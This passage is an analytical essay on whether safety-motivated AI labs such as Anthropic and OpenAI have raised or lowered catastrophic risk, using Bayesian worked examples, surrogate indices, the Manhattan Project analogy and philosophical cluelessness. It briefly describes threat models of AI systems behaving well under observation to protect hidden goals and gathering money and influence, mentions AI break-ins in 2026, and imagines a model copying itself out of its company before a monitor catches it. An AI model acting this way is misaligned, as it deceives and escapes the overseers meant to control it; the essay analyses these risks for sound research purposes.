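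Leike still thought the hardest part was unsolved. He wrote that researchers were working "on easy mode" because people could still read what a model did and see whether it was wrong, which they would not be able to do with superhuman systems. His team had also spent much of 2025 on tasks with no clear right answer, but had made little progress and didn't really know why.

In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (November 2025), Evan Hubinger agreed that most current models were pretty well aligned, but thought the evidence left open how hard alignment would be. He used a scale of difficulty from Chris Olah, one of Anthropic's founders, that runs from trivial, through inventing the steam engine and the Apollo Moon programme, to solving P versus NP, a question theoretical computer scientists have failed to answer for decades. If developers only need to train away bad behaviour that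 they can easily see, the problem is no harder than inventing the steam engine. Hubinger thought it was still very possible that the problem was as hard as Apollo, and that researchers had seen little evidence against this. He was somewhat sceptical that it was as hard as P versus NP.

Early in 2024 Hubinger had listed three ways in which training might produce a model with dangerous goals, and estimated the probability of catastrophe from each. He gave 5 to 10 percent for the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and had since lowered this to between 1 and 5 percent. He gave 10 to 15 percent for catastrophe from later training that selects a harmful character from the many a model can imitate. Researchers had seen this happen, but only with characters that gave themselves away, for example by writing down their bad intentions before acting on them. His largest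 estimate, 20 to 25 percent, was for training on long tasks in the real world, such as running a company. An AI that learns to do this well also learns to gather money and influence, and it may learn to behave well under observation to protect its goals. Hubinger said developers had done little such training, so there was almost no evidence about this danger.

Good behaviour from today's models is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose the probability of such behaviour is 95 percent if alignment is easy, 80 percent if it is intermediate and 70 percent if it is very hard. Someone who started with credences of 30, 40 and 30 percent in these three cases should move to about 35, 39 and 26 percent. In the worked example, this would change the lab's average effect from −0.40 points to −0.45. If, as Anthropic warned, the worst case can look like the best until very powerful systems exist,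 the probabilities of good behaviour in the three cases should be even closer together.

Bad behaviour has been only slightly more informative. The break-ins by Anthropic's and OpenAI's models in the summer of 2026 count against the view that simple fixes had dealt with the problem. But people noticed and could study these failures, which were much more like the problems Hubinger expected developers to handle than the ones he feared.

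The Machine Intelligence Research Institute thinks the hard end of the range is most likely. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) expect human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks fears of an AI takeover are overblown and worries more about a few companies controlling everyone's information, according to TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026).

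These views suggest very different verdicts on a safety-motivated lab. It had little danger to remove if LeCun or Garriga-Alonso is right, but it sped up something that nobody yet knows how to survive if Bensinger and colleagues are. It looks best if the problem is about as hard as the Apollo programme, and Hubinger, an Anthropic employee, puts a lot of weight on roughly that level of difficulty. People who hold this view have the best reason to join such a lab, so his employment there is weak grounds for discounting it. He has also said things that don't flatter Anthropic. Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* quotes him in September 2026 saying that his main fear was superintelligence arising from AI that improves itself, which was happening faster than Anthropic had expected.

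Surveys and overall estimates of risk can't settle the argument, because they combine the difficulty of the problem with people's chances of solving it. Aaron Scher, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, told TVW that the median AI researcher in one survey put the chance of extinction at around 10 percent. A researcher could reach that figure by thinking there is an 80 percent chance that alignment is easy and the danger almost zero, and a 20 percent chance that it is so hard that the risk of catastrophe is about 50 percent. Another could be sure that the difficulty is intermediate and expect a 10 percent chance of failure. In the worked example, the lab raises the risk by an average of 1.4 percentage points under the first researcher's assumptions and lowers it by four points under the second's.

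Effort matters as well as difficulty. Ryan Greenblatt, quoted in Transformer, has written that the risk from misalignment depends heavily on how hard people try, and that political will for international coordination and serious investment in safety could reduce it to 7 percent. Stuart Russell, an AI professor, thought that safe AI was possible but that companies wouldn't build it without regulation. If they are right, a lab could do a lot of good by getting others to try harder, even if its own research contributed little.

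Researchers may learn more about how hard alignment is before transformative AI arrives. Hubinger wants to deliberately build models that are misaligned in known ways, including by training them on long tasks, and see which methods detect or correct the misalignment. Leike hopes to hand much of the alignment work to AI systems that are about as good as human researchers and whose output people could still check. Some of this work has begun. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) compared automated researchers with 28 people experienced in AI safety on ten known alignment failures. But the results cover only failures that existing tests can measure, and may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise.

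A reader of Leike's post also worried that if copies of one model do most of the research, they may all make the same subtle mistake, with no independent group to catch it. Human science corrects itself partly because different people make different mistakes.

### Predicting the end from the beginning

Economists often have to judge a programme years before its main effects appear. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) sets out a way to estimate a long-run effect from short-run measures, called surrogates. If this method worked for AI labs, we could estimate a lab's effect on the risk of catastrophe from things we can already observe, such as its safety research and the policies that rivals copied from it.

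The method needs two sets of data. One comes from an experiment in which researchers know who received the treatment and have the short-run measures, but not yet the final outcome. The other, usually from older cases, includes the short-run measures and the final outcome, but need not record who received the treatment. The older cases show what final outcome to expect for any combination of short-run measures. This expected outcome is the surrogate index. Researchers calculate it for everyone in the experiment, and then

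estimated long-run effect = average index with the treatment − average index without it

Athey and colleagues tested this on a job-training programme that ran in four parts of California. They set aside the long-run results from Riverside and tried to estimate them, using the other three places as the older cases. Data on employment, earnings and welfare payments from the first six quarters gave an estimate close to the true effect over nine years. For employment, the standard error was 35 percent smaller than if they had waited for the long-run results.

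The estimate is reliable only under three assumptions:

1. *Unconfoundedness.* Once researchers adjust for what they know about people beforehand, those who received the treatment don't differ from the others in any way that affects the results.
2. *Surrogacy.* The short-run measures capture every route by which the treatment affects the final outcome.
3. *Comparability.* The short-run measures predict the final outcome equally well in the older cases and the new one, and the older cases include some that resemble the new one.

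An AI lab fails all three. Its founders chose when and where to start it, and there is no similar world without it for comparison. Its largest effect may come from what it later does with a lead, which no present measure captures. There are also no older cases. To build the index, someone would need records of several civilisations that had been through transformative AI, showing how much safety research each had done beforehand and whether it survived. Athey and colleagues recommend building a library of cases in which short-run measures successfully predicted long-run results. No such cases exist for transformative AI, and the first will be available only when we learn the answer for the lab itself.

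The method makes mistakes even with plenty of past cases. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (2023) applied it to 200 experiments at Netflix to test whether two weeks of data would lead to the same decisions as two months. Of the changes the index favoured, 79 percent also passed the two-month test, but the index favoured only 65 percent of all the changes that passed.

A short-run measure can also improve while the final outcome gets worse, which statisticians call the surrogate paradox. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes how a website could increase people's activity in the short run but lose more of them as customers. Similarly, better safety training could make a model more pleasant and reliable, which would attract more users and lead investors to pay for a larger model, so dangerous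 systems would arrive sooner.

Anyone who judges a lab by its safety papers, its policies and the laws it supported is using a rough surrogate index, with weights chosen by judgment instead of data. The right weights depend on how difficult alignment is. A paper on better training methods deserves a lot of weight if alignment is of intermediate difficulty and almost none if it is impossible. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) notes that it is often hard to tell whether results from less capable systems will hold in more powerful ones, so even a method's success today may not help us choose the weight.

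### Acting before the answer

Founders, funders, employees and lawmakers all have to act before anyone knows the sign, and an answer is useful to them only if they can still change their decision. Suppose a funder holds the first set of credences from the worked example and is deciding whether to back a new lab with the same effects. Backing it lowers the risk by 0.4 points on average. If the funder could first learn how hard alignment is, they would back the lab only in the intermediate scenario, and the average reduction would be 1.6 points (40 percent of four). Learning the answer in time therefore lowers the risk by a further 1.2 points on average, but learning it after the lab has spent the money and trained its models is too late to improve that decision.

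A founding verdict matters most to people thinking of starting or funding another safety-motivated lab, including governments considering a public one. They would be repeating the decision made in 2015 and 2021. Even a settled verdict on Anthropic would be only a rough guide for them, because joining a crowded race can do much less harm than joining one with two competitors, and the new lab might have less to contribute. The verdict also matters to a community deciding whether to encourage its members to use this strategy again.

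Employees mostly don't need to know whether founding the lab did more good than harm. Someone offered a job at Anthropic should compare what they would do there with what they would do elsewhere, given that the company exists. Carlsmith took his job on roughly that basis. Coxon didn't rely on a verdict about the founding when he left, either. In a statement quoted by Hindustan Times, he said that trying to solve alignment at speed should require "extraordinary confidence that there are no better trajectories available". That test applies to a lab's next decision, and a lab could fail it even if founding the lab had been right. He was also hopeful that American labs could agree on a slower pace, which he thought the attack on Hugging Face had made easier.

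Existing shareholders are in much the same position as employees. Selling shares to another investor doesn't undo the founding, so whether a sale does good depends on how it affects the company and what the seller does with the money and any votes.

Lawmakers can also do most of their work without knowing whether a safety-motivated lab has done more good than harm. Requiring every developer to submit to outside tests is useful whether Anthropic has raised or lowered the risk so far. If a law would give some companies special privileges, lawmakers need to know how those companies behave compared with their rivals.

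Whether to slow AI development depends directly on how hard alignment is. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues that time matters even if AI systems do most of the alignment research, because those systems need time too. Its sharpest criticism is of people who admit that humanity might survive only by slowing down but still oppose it, since their plan for those cases is in effect to die. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who also oppose racing, offer a serious counterargument: if researchers need more capable systems to make progress on alignment, a slowdown would delay their work too and might gain little. A legislator has to weigh these arguments now, and would face the same choice if two other companies were in the place of OpenAI and Anthropic.

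## Would the outcome of transformative AI settle the question?

If transformative AI arrives without causing a catastrophe, Anthropic's admirers will say that a careful lab helped, and its critics will say that we were lucky. The outcome won't do much to settle their disagreement, because most people on both sides already thought survival was possible.

### What survival would tell us

Imagine someone who thinks the risk of catastrophe would have been 12 percent without a certain lab. They think it equally likely that the lab lowered the risk to 10 percent and that it raised the risk to 15. The chance of survival was therefore 90 percent if the lab helped and 85 percent if it did harm. By Bayes' rule, survival should move their credence that the lab helped from 50 percent to

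(0.5 × 0.90) / (0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.85) = 51.4 percent

A catastrophe would lower it to 40 percent. The table repeats the calculation for a smaller harm and a much larger one.

| Risk if the lab helped | Risk if it did harm | Credence that it helped, after survival | After catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13% | 50.8% | 43.5% |
| 10% | 15% | 51.4% | 40.0% |
| 10% | 50% | 64.3% | 16.7% |

Survival is informative only in the last row, where a harmful lab would have roughly quadrupled the danger. We will see only one world, but with risks of 10 and 15 percent, the person would have to see 52 such worlds survive in a row to be 95 percent sure from survival alone that the lab had helped.

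A catastrophe could also change the verdict, because it would be evidence that alignment was hard. Under the first set of credences in the earlier worked example, the lab lowered the risk by 0.4 percentage points on average. Suppose the total risk with the lab was 2 percent if alignment was easy, 15 percent if it was moderately hard and 60 percent if it was very hard. After a catastrophe, the credence that alignment was very hard should rise to 73 percent, and the estimate of the lab's average effect would change to a 1.2-point increase in risk. If humanity survived, the estimate would change to a 0.9-point reduction.

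The worst catastrophes would leave nobody to do this calculation. Anyone still alive to judge the lab would have seen only the mildly favourable evidence of survival, even if the lab had made things worse and they had been lucky. The philosopher John Leslie's example of a firing squad suggests that survival is still evidence, even though nobody could have observed anything else. If fifty marksmen fire at a prisoner and all miss, the prisoner has good reason to suspect that they meant to miss, even though he could not have observed his own death.

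Even someone who knew whether the lab had raised or lowered the risk of catastrophe wouldn't know whether it had changed the outcome. Suppose the lab raised the risk from 12 to 15 percent by adding new dangers and changed nothing else. If a catastrophe follows, there is an 80 percent chance (12 out of 15) that it would have happened without the lab. If the lab instead cut the risk from 12 to 10 percent by removing dangers, and we survive, the chance that we owe our survival to the lab is only about 2 percent (2 out of 90).

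### Tracing the cause

Investigators could learn more from how a disaster began than from the fact that it happened, but identifying the model responsible might not help much. Suppose the chance of the lab's own model causing a catastrophe is 6 percent if the lab helped and 11 percent if it did harm through carelessness, while the chance of a rival's model causing one is 4 percent either way. If we were initially 50 percent confident that the lab helped, a disaster caused by its model would lower our confidence to about 35 percent, and one caused by a rival's model would leave it unchanged.

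Now suppose that a harmful lab does harm by frightening rivals into hurrying, so that the chance of a disaster is 6 percent from its own model and 9 percent from a rival's. A disaster begun by the lab's model now leaves the credence at 50 percent, and one begun by a rival's lowers it to 31 percent. Investigators would therefore have to examine what led to the disaster. They would learn much more from messages showing that the rival skipped its safety tests because of the lab's latest release than from the name of the model.

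A prevented disaster could be strong evidence in the lab's favour. Suppose a rival's model tries to copy itself out of the company, every other safeguard fails, and a monitoring method the lab invented catches it. If the chance of such an event were 20 percent given that the lab helped and 5 percent given that it did harm, the event would raise our credence that the lab helped from 50 percent to 80 percent. But other people might have invented the same method within weeks, as happened with sparse autoencoders, so we would also have to establish from the records that nobody else was close.

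Near misses are probably more common than catastrophes, and they leave people alive to investigate. Counting them can mislead, though, because a lab that looks hard for them will find more. Companies and governments may also keep the worst ones secret for decades. The Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 was perhaps the closest the world has come to nuclear war, and President Kennedy later put the odds of war at between one in three and even. Historians can learn from documents how near the two sides came, but not how often the same crisis would have ended in war.

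### The race with Germany

The Manhattan Project, the American-led programme that built the first atomic bombs, is a good historical test because some of the people who pushed for it feared the bomb and wanted to stop a worse actor from getting it first.

One of them was Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who left Germany in 1933, soon after Hitler came to power. He thought of the nuclear chain reaction that September and later assigned a patent on it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. After German chemists discovered in December 1938 that uranium atoms could split, Szilard urged physicists outside Germany to stop publishing on the subject. Szilard's *Reminiscences* (1968) describes how Enrico Fermi, who was also working on the problem, called a chain reaction a remote possibility, meaning about 10 percent. Their colleague Isidor Rabi replied that 10 percent is "not a remote possibility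 if it means that we may die of it". Fermi thought the conservative course was to play down the danger, while Szilard thought it was to assume the worst and prepare.

In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt that Szilard had drafted. Einstein (1939) reported that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovakian mines it had taken over, and that the son of a senior German official was attached to a Berlin institute that was repeating American work on uranium. These facts suggested but didn't show that Germany was building a bomb. Many people believed that Germany might have a lead of up to two years, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History.

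The fear peaked in the middle of 1942. In June, Arthur Compton, who ran the project's Chicago laboratory, warned that the Germans could be dropping atomic bombs in 1943, a year before America's were due. He had no intelligence about the German programme and assumed that German scientists knew whatever American ones did. That month Germany decided against a crash programme. Its physicists expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and it needed the materials and workers for other weapons.

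The Allies learned this gradually. By the end of 1943 British intelligence had concluded that the German work was not progressing toward a bomb, but General Leslie Groves, who directed the Manhattan Project, would not rely on that while any doubt remained. In November 1944 Samuel Goudsmit, the scientific leader of a mission that searched captured laboratories, concluded that Germany had no bomb and was not likely to have one in a reasonable time. Further searches in the spring of 1945 confirmed it. When captured German physicists heard about Hiroshima that August, they didn't believe it at first. Werner Heisenberg, the most prominent of them, suggested that some dilettante in America was bluffing, according to transcripts quoted in *What Did the Nazis Know About the Manhattan Project* (2013).

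The Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat had joined the project to deter Hitler from using a bomb. In March 1944 he heard Groves say over dinner that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, then America's allies. Late that year, when it became clear that Germany had given up on building a bomb, Rotblat asked to leave, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from his 1985 essay, he considered why others who had also joined out of fear of Germany stayed. The most common reason was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Some hoped it would save American lives in the war with Japan, and others feared for their careers.

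Szilard stayed too, but by the spring of 1945 he was asking what the bomb was now for. He wrote a memorandum warning Roosevelt of an atomic arms race with the Soviet Union, but Roosevelt died before Szilard could deliver it. President Truman's office sent him to James Byrnes, soon to become secretary of state, who thought American military power would make the Soviets easier to manage. Szilard came away thinking the world might have been better off if he had gone into American politics and Byrnes had studied physics in Hungary, because then there would probably have been no atomic bomb. In July, he and 69 colleagues signed *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), which asked Truman not to use the bomb unless the terms of surrender had been made public in detail and Japan had refused them.

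Fifteen years later Szilard told *U.S. News & World Report* that if America had demonstrated the bomb after the war instead of dropping it on Hiroshima, it could probably have rid the world of atomic bombs if it really wanted to. He said he didn't know whether that would have led to a better world. Rotblat wrote forty years after the war that he could not guarantee he would act differently in a similar situation.

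### What people still dispute

In 1939, Szilard worried most about whether Germany was about to build a bomb. By 1945 everyone could know the answer, but people still disagree about whether starting the American project was good.

*Are you really in a race?*, an essay by Haydn Belfield, a researcher on catastrophic risks, calls the race with Germany a mistake that may have brought nuclear weapons forward by a decade. Belfield doubts that America would have paid for the Manhattan Project in peacetime, and thinks the Soviet Union caught up within four years only because it had spied on the project. He suggests that countries might have had a much better chance of agreeing on controls if the first bomb had arrived after Stalin died in March 1953.

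*Reflections on Making the Atomic Bomb* suggests that without the project, the bomb would have come several years later, but several countries would probably have built it at about the same time. It isn't clear whether that would have been better or worse. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, gives some support to the idea that several countries would have built it by showing that all five major powers of the war had atomic programmes, though most were small. Japan's soon had about 100 researchers, and the Soviet Union's had about 20 scientists in 1943.

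Szilard's part in starting the project is also open to doubt. The committee that Roosevelt set up after Einstein's letter was badly run and had little money. Szilard recalled that between June 1939 and the spring of 1940, nobody in the United States did any experiments on whether natural uranium could sustain a chain reaction. Ord credits much of the later change in the American effort to British scientists, who had worked out that a bomb was practical and sent over their report. When the head of the American committee filed it away, the physicist Mark Oliphant flew over to find out why and persuaded others to act. The United States then spent more than a hundred times as much on the project in three years as it had in the previous three. So even if the project mattered a great deal, the letter could have made little difference.

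Historians also disagree about why Germany's physicists didn't try harder to build an atomic bomb. Some think they had moral doubts, and others think they misjudged what it would take. If they misjudged it, a few better calculations might have led to a real race for the bomb.

People disagree about how to judge Szilard. Katja Grace studied his career for MIRI, looking for lessons about AI, because people had cited him as someone who foresaw a dangerous technology and successfully acted to reduce the risk. Belfield, also looking for lessons about AI, presents him as a cautionary tale.

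Belfield's other main example is the "missile gap". In the late 1950s American analysts feared that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of long-range missiles, but in 1961 American intelligence could find only four. Belfield chose his cases because the fears were mistaken, so we can't use them to estimate how often such fears are right. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022) agrees that some rushes to build new weapons were mistakes but says that others were not. Governments can also underestimate their rivals. American officials expected the first Soviet bomb to take ten years, but it took four.

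Learning that Germany was far behind doesn't show that Szilard chose badly in 1939. Even a modest chance that Hitler would be the only leader with atomic bombs was a strong reason to act, and nobody could rule it out. That reason was much weaker by late 1944. The argument can justify starting the project without justifying everything people did with it later. Likewise, a judgment that founding an AI lab was right wouldn't justify everything the lab did afterward.

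### How far the comparison goes

OpenAI's founders feared Google somewhat as Szilard feared Germany, and in both cases people who worried about a technology helped to build it and then lost control of it. Szilard couldn't stop the bombing of Hiroshima, and when OpenAI's directors fired Altman in 2023, he was back within a week. Rotblat left the Manhattan Project because Germany no longer seemed likely to build a bomb. Safety researchers have also left OpenAI, though most of them left because they thought the company itself had changed.

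The comparison is weaker on whether there was a race. Germany turned out to have a small research programme, but Google was building advanced AI and had some of the best researchers in the world. The founders also believed that Google would be reckless with it, which is doubtful. That belief can't be checked by searching laboratories, as Goudsmit did for a German bomb project, because it concerns what Google would have done without competition.

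Ord also lists other differences, including that the atomic scientists worked on a weapon during a total war and that governments ran the programmes. He hoped in 2022 that new technologies such as AI would therefore avoid the same arms race. That hope looks weaker now that the heads of the leading labs have called for everyone to slow down.

Good motives may also protect us less with AI than with the atomic bomb. A bomb mostly does what its owners want, so it mattered a great deal whether Hitler or Roosevelt had it. If alignment is very hard, a superintelligence built by a careful lab could be about as dangerous as one built by a careless lab. The Manhattan Project's physicists faced one danger that good motives couldn't reduce, that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, but they could study it with calculations before the first test. AI researchers have no comparable calculation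 for superintelligence.

Nuclear history still has no final outcome, which is discouraging for anyone who expects the outcome of transformative AI to settle the question. At a meeting in Chicago soon after Hiroshima, one participant predicted that the Soviet Union would eventually get the bomb and that a new equilibrium would follow. Szilard thought this participant had shown more foresight than anyone else there, but in 1960 he still couldn't say whether the result was an equilibrium. In 2026, after 81 years without an atomic attack, a nuclear war could still change how people judge the decision to build the bomb. The danger may also continue for decades after transformative AI arrives, in which case any judgment based on our having survived so far would be provisional.

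### Consequences that nobody can trace

Some philosophers think we can never know whether an action made the world better overall, however long we wait. James Lenman made the best-known case for this in 2000, in an argument against consequentialism. *Notes on Lenman, “Consequentialism and Cluelessness”* (MIT OpenCourseWare, 2009) sets out his reasoning, which starts with actions that affect which people come to exist. If two people meet a day later, they may have different children, who have different children in turn, and the differences spread without limit. Many actions, both important and trivial, have such effects, so the consequences we can foresee are only a tiny part of the total.

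In Lenman's example, a bandit in ancient Germany spares a pregnant woman, which seems the right thing to do, but she turns out to be a distant ancestor of Hitler. Founding a company that employs thousands of people and changes the working lives of millions must also affect who is born, on an enormous scale.

Philosophers have answered in several ways:

- J. J. C. Smart compared the effects of an action to ripples on a pond, which fade with distance. This is hard to believe about effects on who is born, since each new person has effects of their own.
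- *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, a reply that shares its title with Lenman's paper, argues that invisible stakes don't undermine ordinary judgments of expected value, however high those stakes are. If we have no idea whether the unseen effects are good or bad, they give us no reason to change a judgment based on the effects we can see.
- Dorsey (2012), in *Consequentialism, metaphysical realism and the argument from cluelessness*, compares Lenman's argument to scepticism about the outside world. Our inability to refute the sceptic isn't usually taken as proof that there is no such world, and Dorsey thinks our ignorance of consequences should trouble consequentialists no more than that.

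Hilary Greaves accepted part of the second answer in her 2016 paper "Cluelessness". In what she called simple cases, we have no more reason to expect a distant disaster from one choice than from the other, so we can treat the possibilities as equally likely and ignore them. Helping a stranger across the road might lead to the birth of a dictator, but so might walking past. In complex cases, we have real reasons to expect large effects in both directions and no good way to weigh them. Saving children's lives, for example, could change the size of a country's population, with further consequences that might be good or bad. Yim disputes the distinction in "The Cluelessness Objection Revisited" (2019) and thinks the problem is worse than Greaves believed.

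Judging a lab only on catastrophic risk avoids much of this difficulty. We would need to know whether the lab raised or lowered the probability of a catastrophe, not the total of all the good and bad in the next thousand years. The judgment should preferably cover the risk up to a stated date, because including every later century would bring back Lenman's problem. But it would leave out everything else the lab does, good or bad.

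The sign of a lab's effect is defined by probabilities, not by what actually happened. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 10 percent and depends on countless small accidents, such as who is in charge on a particular day. Opening a bakery in San Francisco might reshuffle all of them. If it did, there would be a 9 percent chance that it had prevented a catastrophe and a 9 percent chance that it had caused one. Those chances cancel, so the bakery doesn't change the risk. An AI lab reshuffles the same accidents, and we can ignore that part of its influence for the same reason.

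We can't ignore the rest, because a safety-motivated lab is a complex case in Greaves's sense even when catastrophe is all we care about. There are strong reasons to think it lowers the risk, through research and better norms, and strong reasons to think it raises the risk, by speeding up AI development and increasing competition. Some philosophers would represent this kind of uncertainty with a range of credences instead of a single number. Suppose someone's credence that the lab helped ranges from 30 to 70 percent, and the risks are 10 and 15 percent as before. If the world survives, the range becomes 31 to 71 percent.

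## How should a provisional verdict be reported?

If a person's credence that a lab helped still ranges from 31 to 71 percent after the world has survived transformative AI, they will have gained little by waiting to speak. The alternative is to give a provisional verdict, a dated judgment clear enough to revise later. Most published verdicts on OpenAI and Anthropic leave out several things a reader would need in order to check or revise them.

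### What readers need to know

The object comes first, because a reader who mistakes a conduct verdict for a founding verdict will look for the wrong evidence.

A verdict on a lab's founding also needs a baseline. In a LessWrong exchange about the labs, one commenter guessed that if an average AI company does 100 units of harm for every dollar it spends, Anthropic does 75. Whether that counts against founding Anthropic depends on where the dollars would otherwise have gone. If average AI companies would have spent them, founding Anthropic prevented 25 units of harm per dollar, but if nobody would have spent them on AI, it caused 75.

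People can also choose a baseline that suits them. In *Anthropic delenda est*, a case for opposing the company, the campaigner Holly Elmore accuses Dario Amodei of "selective counterfactuals". She says he compares Anthropic with worse people building the same AI, and never with what Anthropic could do to stop anyone from building superintelligence. Her complaint bears more on the founders' choice than on whether the lab did more good than harm. The founders could have campaigned against superintelligence, but that isn't the baseline if they probably wouldn't have done it.

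A provisional verdict should carry the date of its latest evidence. For its December 2025 index, the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence on 8 November and listed four new models it had missed as a result. The statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" came out on 18 November 2026. Twelve days later, Amodei announced that the company would delay training its latest model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Anyone who reads the statement in 2027 needs to know that its first signers couldn't have taken the delay into account.

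Without a credence, readers have to guess how serious the author is. When Yudkowsky wrote that OpenAI's launch had trashed humanity's chances, one participant in *How to think about and deal with OpenAI* assumed that at least half of it was bluster, while another thought he was describing the situation as he saw it. Readers also need a rough estimate of the size of the effect. A lab that raised the risk of catastrophe by 0.01 percentage points and one that raised it by five would both be judged harmful, but only the second would be a good reason to reorganise an industry.

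Authors should name the assumptions that could reverse their conclusion if wrong. *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety* (2023) judged OpenAI "a net-positive influence", mainly because its helpful but fallible products let the public discuss AI concretely. A reader who thinks that discussion achieved little can see which assumption to dispute. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi Mowshowitz likewise makes his view of the company depend on how hard the problem is.

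Saying in advance what would change the verdict is harder. An employee who joined Anthropic in 2021 wrote down events that would be grounds for quitting, and later published a few of them, including a severe or wilful violation of the scaling policy. After Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, a commenter asked whether that counted, given that the company had followed its own procedure for changing the policy, and what would count if this didn't. A good test describes an event that two people who disagree about the lab would both agree had happened.

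Interests include more than shares. Carlsmith disclosed that he would accept Anthropic stock, and a commenter replied that having all your friends and colleagues believe something probably distorts your judgment more than the stock does. Critics have interests too, as do people who keep quiet. Hiscott and Hendrycks argue that AI safety organisations seldom criticise Anthropic partly because they fear losing funding or career opportunities. They call Anthropic's leadership roughly the field's only funder. That is hard to reconcile with the sums that Open Philanthropy and Tallinn have given, but organisations could have the same fear if Anthropic's leadership were one funder among several. Disclosing an interest lets readers allow for the bias, though it doesn't remove it.

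Finally, the author should set a date to review the verdict. Without one, people tend to revisit it only after shocking news and miss less dramatic evidence, such as a lab keeping a promise for another year. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) shows how much a scheduled review can change. Since the previous edition, Meta had risen from sixth place to fourth and xAI had fallen from fourth to seventh.

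### Seven real verdicts

The table compares seven verdicts on these points. All of them have a publication date, but none gives a separate date for its evidence.

| Verdict | Object | Baseline | Credence in the sign | Size | Assumptions | What would change it | Interests | Review date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffman, 2017: *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* | Founding | Yes: DeepMind with a comfortable lead | In words | No | Yes | Only "relevant information" | A former housemate at OpenAI | No |
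| Yudkowsky, 2021: "trashed humanity's chances of survival" | Founding | Partly: growing cooperation | No | "Huge" | No | No | No | No |
| Karnofsky, 2023: "highly debatable" | Founding and grant | Partly: a less careful company | In words | No | Partly | No | On public record | No |
| Tallinn, 2025: a world without his money is not "obviously better" | His investment | Yes: venture capitalists pay instead | In words | No | Yes | Partly: effects may still appear | Yes | No |
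| Carlsmith, 2025: "net positive in expectation" | The company's existence | Yes: the AI landscape of 2025 without it | In words | No | Yes | No specific test | Yes | No |
| Center for AI Safety, 2026: "not a safe AI company" | Conduct | No | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| LessWrong commenter: "The numbers are all negative" | Effect per dollar spent | No | Implies near certainty | Uncertain by orders of magnitude | No | No | No | No |

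None of the seven authors gave a probability or promised to revisit the verdict. They also weren't all judging the same thing, so their verdicts shouldn't be counted as seven votes on one question. For example, Tallinn could be right that his money made no difference even if Yudkowsky is also right that OpenAI's launch did enormous harm.

People who repeated Hoffman's title left out the condition on his verdict. His first sentence claims that OpenAI makes humanity less safe *if* there is anything we can do now about the risks of superintelligence, so someone who thinks nothing can be done yet need not disagree with him.

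The LessWrong commenter was sure of the sign of every major lab's effect but unsure of its size by orders of magnitude. That is consistent if the labs do almost no good. If they do some good, uncertainty about the size usually makes the sign uncertain too. Suppose a lab is equally likely to have added 0.03, 0.3 or 3 percentage points of risk and, independently, equally likely to have removed 0.01, 0.1 or 1. The typical harm is three times the typical benefit, but the benefit is larger in three of the nine combinations, so there is a one in three chance that the lab did more good than harm.

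### Likelihood and confidence

Two people can both have a credence of 50 percent even though one has read nothing about the lab and the other has read everything and found strong evidence on both sides. The next good document will probably change the first person's credence much more.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, reports likelihood and confidence separately. On its likelihood scale, "likely" means a probability of at least 66 percent, "very likely" at least 90 percent, and "about as likely as not" between 33 and 66 percent. Its confidence scale has five levels, from very low to very high, based on how much good evidence there is and how well it agrees. Some LessWrong writers make the same distinction informally by opening with an "epistemic status". One participant in the 2021 debate about OpenAI began some remarks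 on open-source AI by saying they were not an expert and had not thought very deeply about it.

Under the IPCC's convention, a likelihood term implies high confidence unless otherwise stated. That is too strict for verdicts on AI labs, because hardly anyone could give a number under it, and funders and employees have to act anyway. An estimate of "forty percent, low confidence" is more useful to them than no estimate. Agreement should also count for less than it does in climate science, because so many of the people judging these labs know one another.

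### Forecasts about two worlds

Subtracting one conditional forecast from another can give the wrong sign for a lab's effect. For example, forecasters might be asked for the chance of catastrophe if Anthropic closes next year and the chance if it doesn't.

Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that next year is alarming. The risk of a later catastrophe is 30 percent after an alarming year and 5 percent after a calm one. Anthropic has a 20 percent chance of closing in an alarming year and a 2 percent chance in a calm one, and closing would cut the risk by a fifth in either case. An honest forecaster who knows all this will give an 18 percent chance of catastrophe if Anthropic closes and 9 percent if it stays open. Closing appears to double the risk, even though it reduces it, because Anthropic would mostly close in alarming years.

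*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad et al., 2021) describes the same problem with mask mandates during the COVID-19 pandemic. Governments were more likely to impose a mandate when deaths were high, so a forecaster could predict more deaths with a mandate than without one and still believe that masks saved lives. The paper proposes asking forecasters to suppose that the policy starts immediately, with everything else unchanged. For a founding verdict, the equivalent is to suppose that OpenAI's founders had dropped their plan on the morning of the launch, for a reason unrelated to AI. The forecaster then doesn't have to consider what circumstances would have led them to drop it.

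### Questions that resolve soon

Forecasters learn from being wrong, but nobody will score their forecasts of a catastrophe in 2050 for a long time. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) lists slow feedback and the lack of good short-run substitutes among the obstacles to forecasting such risks. An indicator question is an attempt at a substitute. It resolves within a year or two, and the probability of a given answer should depend on whether the lab helped or did harm.

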